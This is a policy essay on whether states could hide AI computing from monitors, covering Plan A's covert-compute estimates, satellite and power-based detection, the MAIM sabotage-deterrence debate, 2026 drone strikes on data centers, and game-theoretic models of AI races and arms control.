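The most detailed public estimate of how much computing a state could hide is in *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. The group makes forecasts, and its members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The group calls this course Plan A and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction of what governments will do.

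The two governments in Plan A take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centers that each side can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the plan's estimate that monitors will locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centers too big to hide, and chip makers' customer records lead to most of the rest. The summary's author helped write parts of Plan A, so it is a sympathetic account.

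The group assumes that the American government carries out the plan competently and that China cheats competently, starting a year before the agreement. It estimates an 80 percent probability that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without leaving the United States unambiguous evidence. If monitors locate 98.5 percent of the computing, the 1.5 percent they miss is near the pessimistic end of the group's range.

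Even small percentages represent many chips, because the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. The table converts the shares to computing capacity. It also shows how long each hidden project would need for a training run of 10^27 operations, ten times as many as a recent frontier run, if its chips ran at a third of their peak rate. The last column is calculated.

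| Estimate | Share of world total | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 80 percent range | 0.1% | 200,000 | 88 days |
| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 | 35 days |
| Median, before allowing for detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million | 12 days |
| High end of the 80 percent range | 1.4% | 2.8 million | 6 days |

Even the smallest of these projects would have twice the computing power of the world's leading data centers in mid-2024. The scenario's 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 500 MW with today's chips, but only 100 to 130 MW with chips as efficient as those Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028. That lower range is close to the 100 MW that Koopmanschap and Barten think an owner could hide, though with difficulty. A cheating state could also divide the chips among several sites.

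The group nevertheless expects a covert project to progress slowly. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research and development, which is about 200 times the computing power of the covert project. Researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as to train the final model, so a project with so little would fall behind. According to Astral Codex Ten, the resulting estimate is that the hidden AI would take more than a decade to become dangerous.

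That decade depends on how much the covert project can learn from others. Plan A makes AI research public, so a hidden team could read about every new method and use it without running the experiments itself. To limit this, the plan would improve the open AI systems mainly by adding computing power and would hold back improvements in algorithms, because a hidden project could copy the algorithms but not the computing power. Readers have objected that nothing stops a secret team from rediscovering the withheld methods.

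The objection has some force. A ratio of 200 to 1 is good evidence that the covert project would stay behind the open ones, but weaker evidence that it would stay harmless for ten years, because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system needs. The date of the agreement matters too. If governments signed only after AI systems had taken over most AI research, a hidden project could start with those systems and get more out of the same chips.

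In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) writes that many members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain. He thinks more work could improve the estimates considerably. The range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent spans a factor of 14, and it holds only if the American side does its job well. A less capable monitor could lose track of more, if the smuggling record is a guide to ordinary competence. The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3 percent of the 20.2 million in the chip count.

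### Where heat and images fit among other evidence

Koopmanschap and Barten divide monitoring an AI agreement into three tasks: stopping new chips from leaving the system, making sure that known sites obey the rules, and finding chips that are already hidden. They compared eight sets of proposals and found that most attention goes to known sites. Heat, cooling equipment and power lines matter mainly for finding hidden sites.

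The two broadest of those studies are *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Baker's team proposes six layers, so that a cheat who defeats one still faces the others. Some layers use the chips' own security features or devices attached to the chips, and others rely on people, such as inspectors and whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart list up to a hundred measures. The middle columns of the table follow Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison.

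| Evidence | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Yes | Yes | Satellites |
| Electricity use | No | Yes | Help from the utility |
| Intercepted communications | Yes | Yes | Access to networks |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | A safe way for them to report |
| Interviews and human sources | Yes | Yes | Consent for interviews |
| Short-notice inspections | Yes | Yes | Consent to enter any suspect site |
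| Tracking of chip production | Yes | Yes | Help from chip makers |
| Financial records | No | Yes | Help from banks |

Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in another. Chip records put a limit on how much computing power could be missing but don't show where it is. A whistleblower may name a site without knowing how many chips it holds. Satellite images can then show whether the site has enough cooling and power for the claim to be true, and inspectors can go inside. In a country where monitors have no leads, satellites can still rule out very large sites in the open, which forces a cheat to accept the expense and delay of hiding.

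Satellites also keep working when cooperation ends. A government can expel inspectors, forbid interviews and cut off access to its utility's records in a day, but it can't stop a rival's satellites from passing overhead. National technical means are therefore a good backup in case inspections end, although they are a poor substitute for them.

The chance that an informant exposes a project depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each person on a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it in any year. With 500 people, the chance that at least one exposes it is 39 percent in one year and 78 percent over three years, compared with 5 percent and 14 percent for 50 people. These figures assume that the report reaches someone who believes it and that people decide independently, though members of a frightened or loyal workforce may all stay silent.

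If monitors stopped new chips from leaking, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, at the start of the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten think new chips can be controlled today because the supply chain depends on so few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced logic chips. Three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

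A hidden project would then have to rely on the chips it started with. If 5 percent of them failed each year, about 60 percent would still work after ten years. Whether the project grew weaker or stronger over time would depend on how much more it could do with each remaining chip.

### Why falling requirements favour the hidden project

Better chips and better training methods both shrink the site that a dangerous project needs. If computing per watt keeps growing 1.6-fold a year and better methods halve the number of operations needed each year (a rate chosen for illustration), the power requirement will fall by a factor of 3.2 every year.

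| Years from now | Power needed with better chips only | With better chips and methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 1 | 63 MW | 31 MW |
| 2 | 39 MW | 10 MW |
| 3 | 24 MW | 3 MW |
| 4 | 15 MW | 1 MW |
| 5 | 10 MW | 0.3 MW |

The project reaches the detection floor for undisguised sites, about 10 MW, after two years instead of five. After five years it needs no more power than a large supermarket. Monitors also have more innocent sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers in the world above 0.1 MW, many times the number above 10 MW. Many other businesses use as much power as the smaller data centers. A small site also employs fewer people who might talk and leaves fewer permits and contracts.

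Methods that need less computing power also weaken chip accounting. If a dangerous project takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today and the requirement halves every year, a million missing H100-equivalents could supply ten such projects now and 320 in five years, even if no more chips are smuggled.

Nuclear monitoring went through a similar change. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium with a few percent of the electricity needed for gaseous diffusion, the method they replaced. Reeves could estimate a diffusion plant's output from its power lines, but a centrifuge plant with the same output would have used a few tens of megawatts, less than his margin of error. Inspectors came to rely more on declarations, visits and tracing the special parts that centrifuges need.

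The AI equivalent would be to rely more on tracking chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten argue holds up better as requirements fall. A monitor who follows each chip from the factory can track it whether it ends up in a group of 100 or 100,000. But lower requirements also make stealing a few chips in transit more worthwhile, and might eventually let a project use simpler chips from a secret factory or consumer graphics cards. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyze consumer chips. They expect hidden sites to become impossible to find well before secret factories become practical.

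Astral Codex Ten concludes that an agreement of this kind can last only a limited time. Once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous system, neither side can verify that the other isn't doing so. The work under Plan A is therefore meant to finish within a decade or two, while monitoring still works. Governments could extend this period by restricting research on more efficient methods, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that nobody has worked out how much time such bans would add. Astral Codex Ten also warns that stopping progress completely might take authoritarian measures.

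How much a small hidden project matters depends partly on what everyone else is doing. In Plan A, the open AI systems keep improving under supervision, so a secret AI project with 100,000 chips would be far behind them and might give its owner little advantage. If an agreement instead shut down advanced AI development everywhere, the same project could be the most powerful in the world.

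## Deterrence when data centers are visible to rivals

A government that has located a rival's data center can threaten to attack it. The cooling plant and substation that reveal the site are also among its easiest parts to wreck because they are usually outdoors. Some strategists think this weakness could prevent a dangerous AI race, because a state would have little reason to try to build a dominant AI system if its rivals could see the project and stop it. Critics reply that rivals can't see the progress inside the building, so they might attack a harmless site or miss a dangerous one.

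### The case for deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They took the name from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower knew it could not survive the other's nuclear retaliation.

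If only one state had superintelligence, it might develop weapons that overwhelmed everyone else's, perhaps even their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Either way, rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and sabotage it before it was finished. Every state can foresee this, so none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in this position, with or without a treaty.

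They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spies find out what the rival's AI developers are doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage the training run, so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data center's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
4. Missiles or other weapons hit the data center or its power supply.
5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

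*Superintelligence Strategy* expects that states will rarely need to use missiles, but it also argues that no one can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. According to the paper, if the United States gathered its best researchers and chips in a desert compound to build superintelligence, China could easily watch the site by satellite and strike first.

MAIM depends on observation more than nuclear deterrence does. A country knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack and can then retaliate. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, while the evidence is still incomplete. The table divides this task into four steps and compares each with what a monitor can learn from outside.

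| Step | What the rival has to know | What heat, images and power lines show |
|---|---|---|
| See the project | Where the large sites are | A lot, if the sites are in the open and above about 10 MW |
| Recognise a dangerous bid | Whether the work could lead to dominance | Almost nothing |
| Attribute it | Which government or company controls the model | Little, because developers often rent computers |
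| Strike in time | How close the project is to success | Progress in construction, but not in research |

Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers. That is fair for today's largest sites but too optimistic for a hidden site of 10 to 100 MW. Attribution can also go wrong. If a Chinese company trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia, an American strike would hit a third country and probably many unrelated customers.

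The team recognises that seeing a site doesn't reveal its purpose. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, similar to the flights that the Open Skies Treaty allowed countries to make over one another's territory to check for military preparations. They also suggest that AI systems could carry out the inspections and report only whether a site complied, which would protect the owner's secrets, though nobody has yet built an AI inspector that two hostile governments would both trust.

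### Progress that rivals can't see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), political scientist Jason Ross Arnold accepts much of this reasoning but doubts that states can observe enough to act on it. MAIM relies mainly on chips, computing power and data centers as measures of progress. Arnold thinks that new algorithms, model designs and ways to learn more from less data could matter as much, and none of these requires new power infrastructure that rivals could see. The research is also spread over many laboratories, some with several offices, so an intelligence service can't watch just one site.

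His main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 cost far less and needed much less infrastructure than the leading American models, which its developers partly credited to better algorithms. The release shocked financial markets. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them, and counting Chinese data centers would not have prepared them for it.

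DeepSeek is good evidence that governments can misjudge a rival's progress, but weaker evidence that they would miss a decisive breakthrough. R1 brought the company close to its American competitors but didn't give China dominance, and the company published the model instead of hiding it. The officials' surprise also doesn't prove that intelligence analysts knew nothing.

The essay by West Point's Modern War Institute compares this with the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. American and British weather aircraft picked up radioactive particles on paper filters in the following days and weeks. Even so, some senior American officials did not want to believe that their monopoly was over. A training run that produced superintelligence would release no such particles and would give off the same heat as a run that failed.

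Arnold warns of two opposite errors. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, take it for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or they might miss a new model design and do nothing while China pulled ahead. A state that fears the second error much more than the first has reason to attack on very weak evidence. Let *p* be the probability that a site is dangerous, *M* the harm from ignoring a dangerous site, and *W* the harm from attacking a harmless one. If an attack would remove the danger, the state does better by attacking when

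p × M > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (W + M)

A state that considers a missed breakthrough 20 times as bad as a mistaken attack should attack if the probability of a secret military project is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. In the earlier example of a 150 MW site in a rival country, the monitor put that probability at 6 percent from heat alone. The state would attack before it knew who owned the site, and it would be wrong 94 times in 100. If it thought both errors equally bad, for instance because a mistaken attack could start a nuclear war, it would wait until the probability passed 50 percent. In the example, reaching that level took evidence about the owner, the guards and a large order of chips.

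If a laboratory could go from a breakthrough to superintelligence in days, a rival would find it harder to wait, because it might have no time to confirm its suspicions. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked as soon as it seems close to success, and so feels pressure to attack first.

Better spying might not calm either side. A spy who can check a laboratory's progress can usually steal its methods too, so the victim can't tell monitoring from an attempt to catch up. A government might also spread false reports understating its AI's abilities to avoid sabotage, which would make a rival less willing to trust reassuring evidence even when it was true.

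### Where to draw the line, and whether sabotage would work

Deterrence also requires the other side to know what it must not do. *Refining MAIM* (2025) checks MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. Three of the conditions concern the red line. A state must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing it, rivals must be able to monitor it, and everyone must understand where it is. Two more concern whether the threat is credible. The last two are that the threatened penalty outweighs the gain and that the other side responds to penalties at all.

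Hendrycks has proposed a red line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. MIRI objects that this comes very late, leaving rivals little time to react. It is also hard to say when a laboratory has crossed the line, because AI systems take over research gradually. A model built to write ordinary software may also turn out to be good at AI research. Developers often can't predict this themselves, and a foreign government would have to judge it from outside.

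In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also points out that the United States could add chips and lengthen its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Satellite images would show every new building, but knowing the size of a site doesn't help a government decide which extension would justify a war.

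MIRI also finds the plan for inspections circular. A state needs a believable threat to obtain inspections, but the threat is to respond if the rival crosses a certain line, and the state can't monitor that line until it has inspections. It could threaten something else to get inspectors in, such as the rival's other industries, but that would be a much more dangerous kind of coercion.

Sabotage may only delay a project rather than stop it. Developers check a model's performance throughout training and save copies, so they can go back to one saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. MIRI adds that in the war games it has seen, sabotage slowed the American and Chinese projects but never halted them. The results of those games reflect what players and referees found plausible,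 so they are weaker evidence than the Stuxnet attack.

A delay may not deter a state that expects an enormous prize. Suppose that success is worth *G* to it, that a sabotaged project costs it *C*, and that sabotage succeeds with probability *s*. A state that cares only about the average outcome will go ahead if

(1 − s) × G > s × C, or s < G / (G + C)

If the prize is nine times the cost, sabotage has to succeed more than 90 percent of the time to deter a government from pursuing it. If sabotage takes four steps that can fail independently, like those in the table, each would have to work about 97 percent of the time. Governments usually dislike large risks, so a lower success rate might deter a cautious one, but a government that feared defeat if it did nothing might be deterred only by a higher rate.

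Delaney gives his own odds for the case in which the United States leads and China considers sabotage. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at 70 percent. If it did, he sees a 60 percent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

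So he thinks MAIM has about a one-in-four chance of describing what will happen. This is one analyst's judgment, and he has partial doubts about every link. He also suggests that sabotage could work without destroying anything. If China claimed to have planted a hidden flaw in an American model, the armed forces might not dare to use it.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. This fits the evidence far better, because a monitor can estimate a data center's power from a photograph but can't detect automated research that way. However, governments would have to give up many useful AI systems along with the dangerous ones, well before the danger was obvious.

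### The reply to the critics

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, answered these objections in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025).

They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that governments would fear one another's projects even without MAIM, and that inspections and clear warnings would make mistakes rarer. This answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but not Arnold's main point, because a policy of stopping dangerous projects still needs some way to recognise them.

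Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can deter without an exact trigger. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. This is a good answer to critics who demand precise red lines, and Delaney lists the same argument in MAIM's favour. But the example doesn't help with monitoring, because everyone would notice a grid failure, while automated research inside a rival's laboratory could go unnoticed.

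They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. If it is faster, states could agree on earlier lines. Whether this answers the objection about speed depends on a forecast that nobody can yet check. Agreeing on earlier lines would also bring their position closer to MIRI's.

Some critics complained that a victim might not know who had sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this doesn't matter, because MAIM works by stopping projects, not by retaliation. They are right about the most direct effect of sabotage. However, they also want states to use small attacks to communicate growing alarm. Secret sabotage can avoid a diplomatic crisis, but it doesn't warn a developer who blames the failed training run on a software bug.

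MAIM's defenders argue that it can be useful even if attacks wouldn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Slowing a rival is still worth something, but this is a weaker claim than the original paper's, which was that states must expect rivals to disable their projects before completion.

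They don't directly answer MIRI's circularity problem, but they say that fear of sabotage would gradually push states towards inspections, and that espionage could supply enough evidence at first. That might work between governments that want a way out of the race, though it seems less likely to work on one that believes it's about to win.

### Attacks on data centers in 2026

The published debate took place before any large cloud company had suffered a confirmed military attack. On March 1, 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), Amazon confirmed direct hits on two sites in the United Arab Emirates and damage in Bahrain from a drone that landed nearby. The attacks damaged buildings and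 power supplies, and in some cases water from fire-fighting caused further damage.

Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it did computing for the American military. Amazon declined to comment on the claim. By Iran's account, then, it chose the site because of this customer, not because of any advanced AI project.

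In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both sides have hit data centers. Chris Stokel-Walker reports in *Scientific American* (2026) that a Russian attack on September 23 destroyed a Kyiv data center owned by the hosting company MiroHost. On October 8 a Ukrainian drone set fire to a data center in Sasovo owned by Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, and stopped all work there, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). Euronews reports in *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) that by October 23, drones had hit three Yandex sites, a center of the bank Sber and a server farm of the social network VKontakte.

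It is less clear whether Ukraine chose these targets for their AI computing. Sasovo houses two of the three supercomputers that train Yandex's language model, according to *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* (Kanchwala, 2026). A Reuters story, which KSL carried as *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, described the attacks as "appearing to target" Russia's AI ambitions. But President Zelensky did not claim the first strikes and said only that Ukraine responds "in mirror-like fashion", which could mean the strikes were revenge for attacks such as the one in Kyiv. The strikes also disrupted payments and navigation, which would be reason enough to attack in wartime.

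These attacks show that known data centers are vulnerable to drones, which are much cheaper than the hypersonic missiles in Hendrycks and colleagues' argument. They don't test MAIM directly, because the countries were already at war and no report suggests that the victims were close to superintelligence. The reports also don't describe anyone finding a hidden site by its heat.

If a project depends on one or two sites, physical damage may set it back much longer than MIRI's examples of cyber sabotage suggest. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that Amazon's damaged sites were still offline in September, and experts told Euronews that repairs in Russia could take months or years. By contrast, when unknown hackers wiped servers at the Russian hosting company Beget on November 2, the company had backups of most customers' files, according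 to UA.News' *Hackers deleted cloud data belonging to customers of the Russian hosting provider* (2026).

A project with spare capacity elsewhere would recover faster. MiroHost lost its whole building in Kyiv, but the loss affected only about one customer in 20 because the company had reserved computers in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. An attacker would have to hit many large sites at about the same time to delay the entire American AI industry by Delaney's six months.

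### How owners and rivals respond

Owners who fear an attack have a reason to put their computers underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this takes three to five times as long as ordinary construction and can raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. A site that takes two years to build on the surface would take at least six underground. If the largest site's power keeps doubling every year, it will grow 16-fold in those four extra years, and the underground site would be hard to expand. An attacker could still hit its heat outlets or power supply. Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore probably right that hiding a frontier site from missiles is impractical for now.

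The long construction period also gives rivals a reason to strike early, because they can see the excavation and know that the site will be harder to destroy once it's finished. Israel faced a similar deadline in Syria, where it bombed a reactor that had not yet started operating. Striking an AI project early means striking before anyone can know what the computers will do, so mistakes are more likely.

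To avoid this pressure, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify large data centers. Their model is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses, so that neither could hope to survive a nuclear war it had started. If a rival protects its project despite repeated warnings, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat that as evidence of hostile intentions.

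The attacks of 2026 weaken that inference, because owners now have an ordinary reason to protect their sites. The United Arab Emirates is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, and UA.News reports that Russia plans to build them. Peter Judge of Uptime Institute told *Scientific American* that operators could screen generators and ventilation equipment and hang nets to obstruct aerial reconnaissance. Even nets would make it harder to count fans in a satellite image, whether or not the owner has anything to hide.

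Owners can also make sabotage a less credible threat by dispersing their computers, because an attacker then has to find and hit dozens of modest buildings. An owner who disperses for safety therefore looks much like one hiding a secret project.

The right policy depends on whether a government wants MAIM to work. Delaney notes that someone who preferred to let the United States race ahead would harden data centers, invest in dispersed training and threaten severe retaliation. A supporter of MAIM would instead build data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid the strictest computer security so that rivals could see what was happening there. Remote sites should also be easier to monitor, since few nearby buildings would have similar cooling equipment.

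Some states may want rivals to see their data centers. Rivals who see rows of working chillers can infer that the owner has a lot of computing power, and if the campus is unprotected, they may also infer that the owner isn't preparing for a fight. But a state could exaggerate its computing power by running electric heaters in an empty building. With real cooling equipment, the building would look much the same in a thermal image as a full one. Heaters that drew 100 MW would use about $44 million of electricity a year at an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, while 100,000 AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion.

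## Whether seeing a rival's computing slows or speeds an arms race

A government that sees a rival building data centers may decide to build more of its own. It may also find that it had overestimated the rival, and relax. The Cold War has examples of both reactions.

### The missile gap and Sputnik

In the late 1950s many American officials feared a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that could reach the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, report that the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of these missiles as early as 1959.

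In June 1961, American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 missile launchers, in a now-declassified National Intelligence Estimate. In September, with much better satellite coverage, they lowered the estimate to 10 to 25. Even that was too high, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, who give figures of 4 Soviet and 40 American missiles for 1961.

The new figures removed the fear of a Soviet lead, but they didn't end the American build-up. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, about 96 percent of them built after it learned that it was ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly sharing its real numbers. The timing of the build-up makes that doubtful, though a programme that begins in fear can gain contracts and supporters that keep it going after the fear has passed.

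Seeing a rival's success can also start a race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then raised its priority, and the first American satellite followed within four months. But secrecy does not always prevent a race. The United States pressed on with the atomic bomb partly because its leaders did not know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

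Satellite images calm a government only when the truth is less alarming than what it had imagined. An AI construction boom probably resembles Sputnik more than the missile gap, because the buildings are real. If images showed a rival adding two gigawatts a year, officials couldn't dismiss it as a bluff, and companies that wanted cheap power or quick permits would have a good argument for getting them.

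### A model in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies a different danger, that competitors in a hurry neglect safety. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

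A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given the others' choices.

Suppose two bitter rivals, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If each knows only its own capability, its best safety level is *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), which here is half its capability. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25 percent risk of disaster.

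Now suppose that both know both numbers. The weaker team trails by Δ = 0.3, so it can win if it cuts its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore stops trying to overtake when

s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ/e

The leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and the risk of disaster rises to 70 percent. If the weaker team's capability had been 0.4, the lead would have been 1.1, the leader could have taken every precaution, and the risk would have fallen from 25 percent to zero. Knowing capabilities therefore raises the risk in a close race and lowers it when one team is far ahead.

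The table gives the average risk of disaster over all the capabilities that teams might have, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know their own strength, because a team that doesn't know whether it is weak has less reason to gamble. But a government almost certainly knows how many chips it owns, so the last two columns are more relevant to it. Open knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge in the first row and safer in the second, where the teams are less hostile and µ is smaller. With five teams, the danger is almost the same for both.

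These results depend heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Under that rule even a tiny lead decides the race, so two teams that know they are evenly matched will give up nearly all their precautions. The teams in the model also can't build more capacity, attack one another or make a treaty, which are the choices that matter most in a contest over data centers.

### Adding luck to the race

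Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of this set-up but let the weaker side win sometimes. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, the first state's chance of winning is

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

The number *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. When *m* is zero, luck alone determines the winner. As *m* grows, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

Consider two equally capable states that both know they are equal. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *md*/4, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing. The cut also costs it *d*/2, because it wins half the time and then faces the extra risk itself. The two effects balance at

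s = 2/(me)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table applies this to an enmity of 0.9. Its middle column shows how much a state gains from a lead of 0.1, which it could buy with ten percentage points of extra disaster risk.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Risk of disaster between known equals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 44% |
| 6 | 65% | 63% |
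| 10 | 73% | 78% |

Most pairs of states are unequal in capability, and knowing each other's capabilities lets a state that is far behind stop taking risks. In the paper's main example, with the same enmity and µ = 1.44, this benefit outweighs the danger of close races when *m* is below about 6. Above that, the race is safer if each state knows only its own capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that the risk rises if the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, because each state then benefits less from its own precautions.

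The paper matches the model to four historical cases. The space race was close and public, and it sped up. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced against it. In the missile race, the United States wrongly believed it was far behind and took risks to catch up. Most countries in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty know that they are far behind the nuclear powers and don't try to compete. The cases are good illustrations, but they can't test the model because they were chosen to illustrate it.

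Nobody has measured the decisiveness of AI development. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in a new field and high when researchers are improving something that already works. If progress came mainly from training larger versions of known models, a lead in chips would be fairly decisive, and openness between close rivals would be dangerous. DeepSeek's success with much less infrastructure suggests that luck and ingenuity still matter a lot, which favours openness.

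Both models also assume that states learn one another's capabilities exactly, but heat and cooling equipment reveal only computing power. Two states with five gigawatts each would look evenly matched from orbit and might cut corners as a result, even if one had far better algorithms and no reason to worry. Remote observation therefore gives states some of the knowledge in these models, but it can also mislead them about their relative capabilities.

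### What a state gives away when it opens its doors

States could agree to limit the race. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that arming costs both sides money, so both should prefer a deal that leaves them equally secure for less. The lack of such deals is usually explained by fear of secret cheating. A state could end that fear by giving inspectors unrestricted access, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors would learn more than whether the state is keeping its word.

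Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that guarded him. The inspectors had good reason to visit that office, which had hidden the weapons programmes, but Saddam also had good reason to keep them out, because the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

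Monitoring under an agreement must therefore reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement "closed" if each side watches the other from outside and "open" if each side admits inspectors or gives them information.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in a dockyard that spies and journalists could watch, so an agreement without inspections was enough. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and checking them would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have discovered how small its stocks of war material were.

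The same thing happened in the Cold War. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks, SALT I, succeeded in 1972 after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned missiles on mobile launchers, which could evade the satellites by moving at night. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile plant that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

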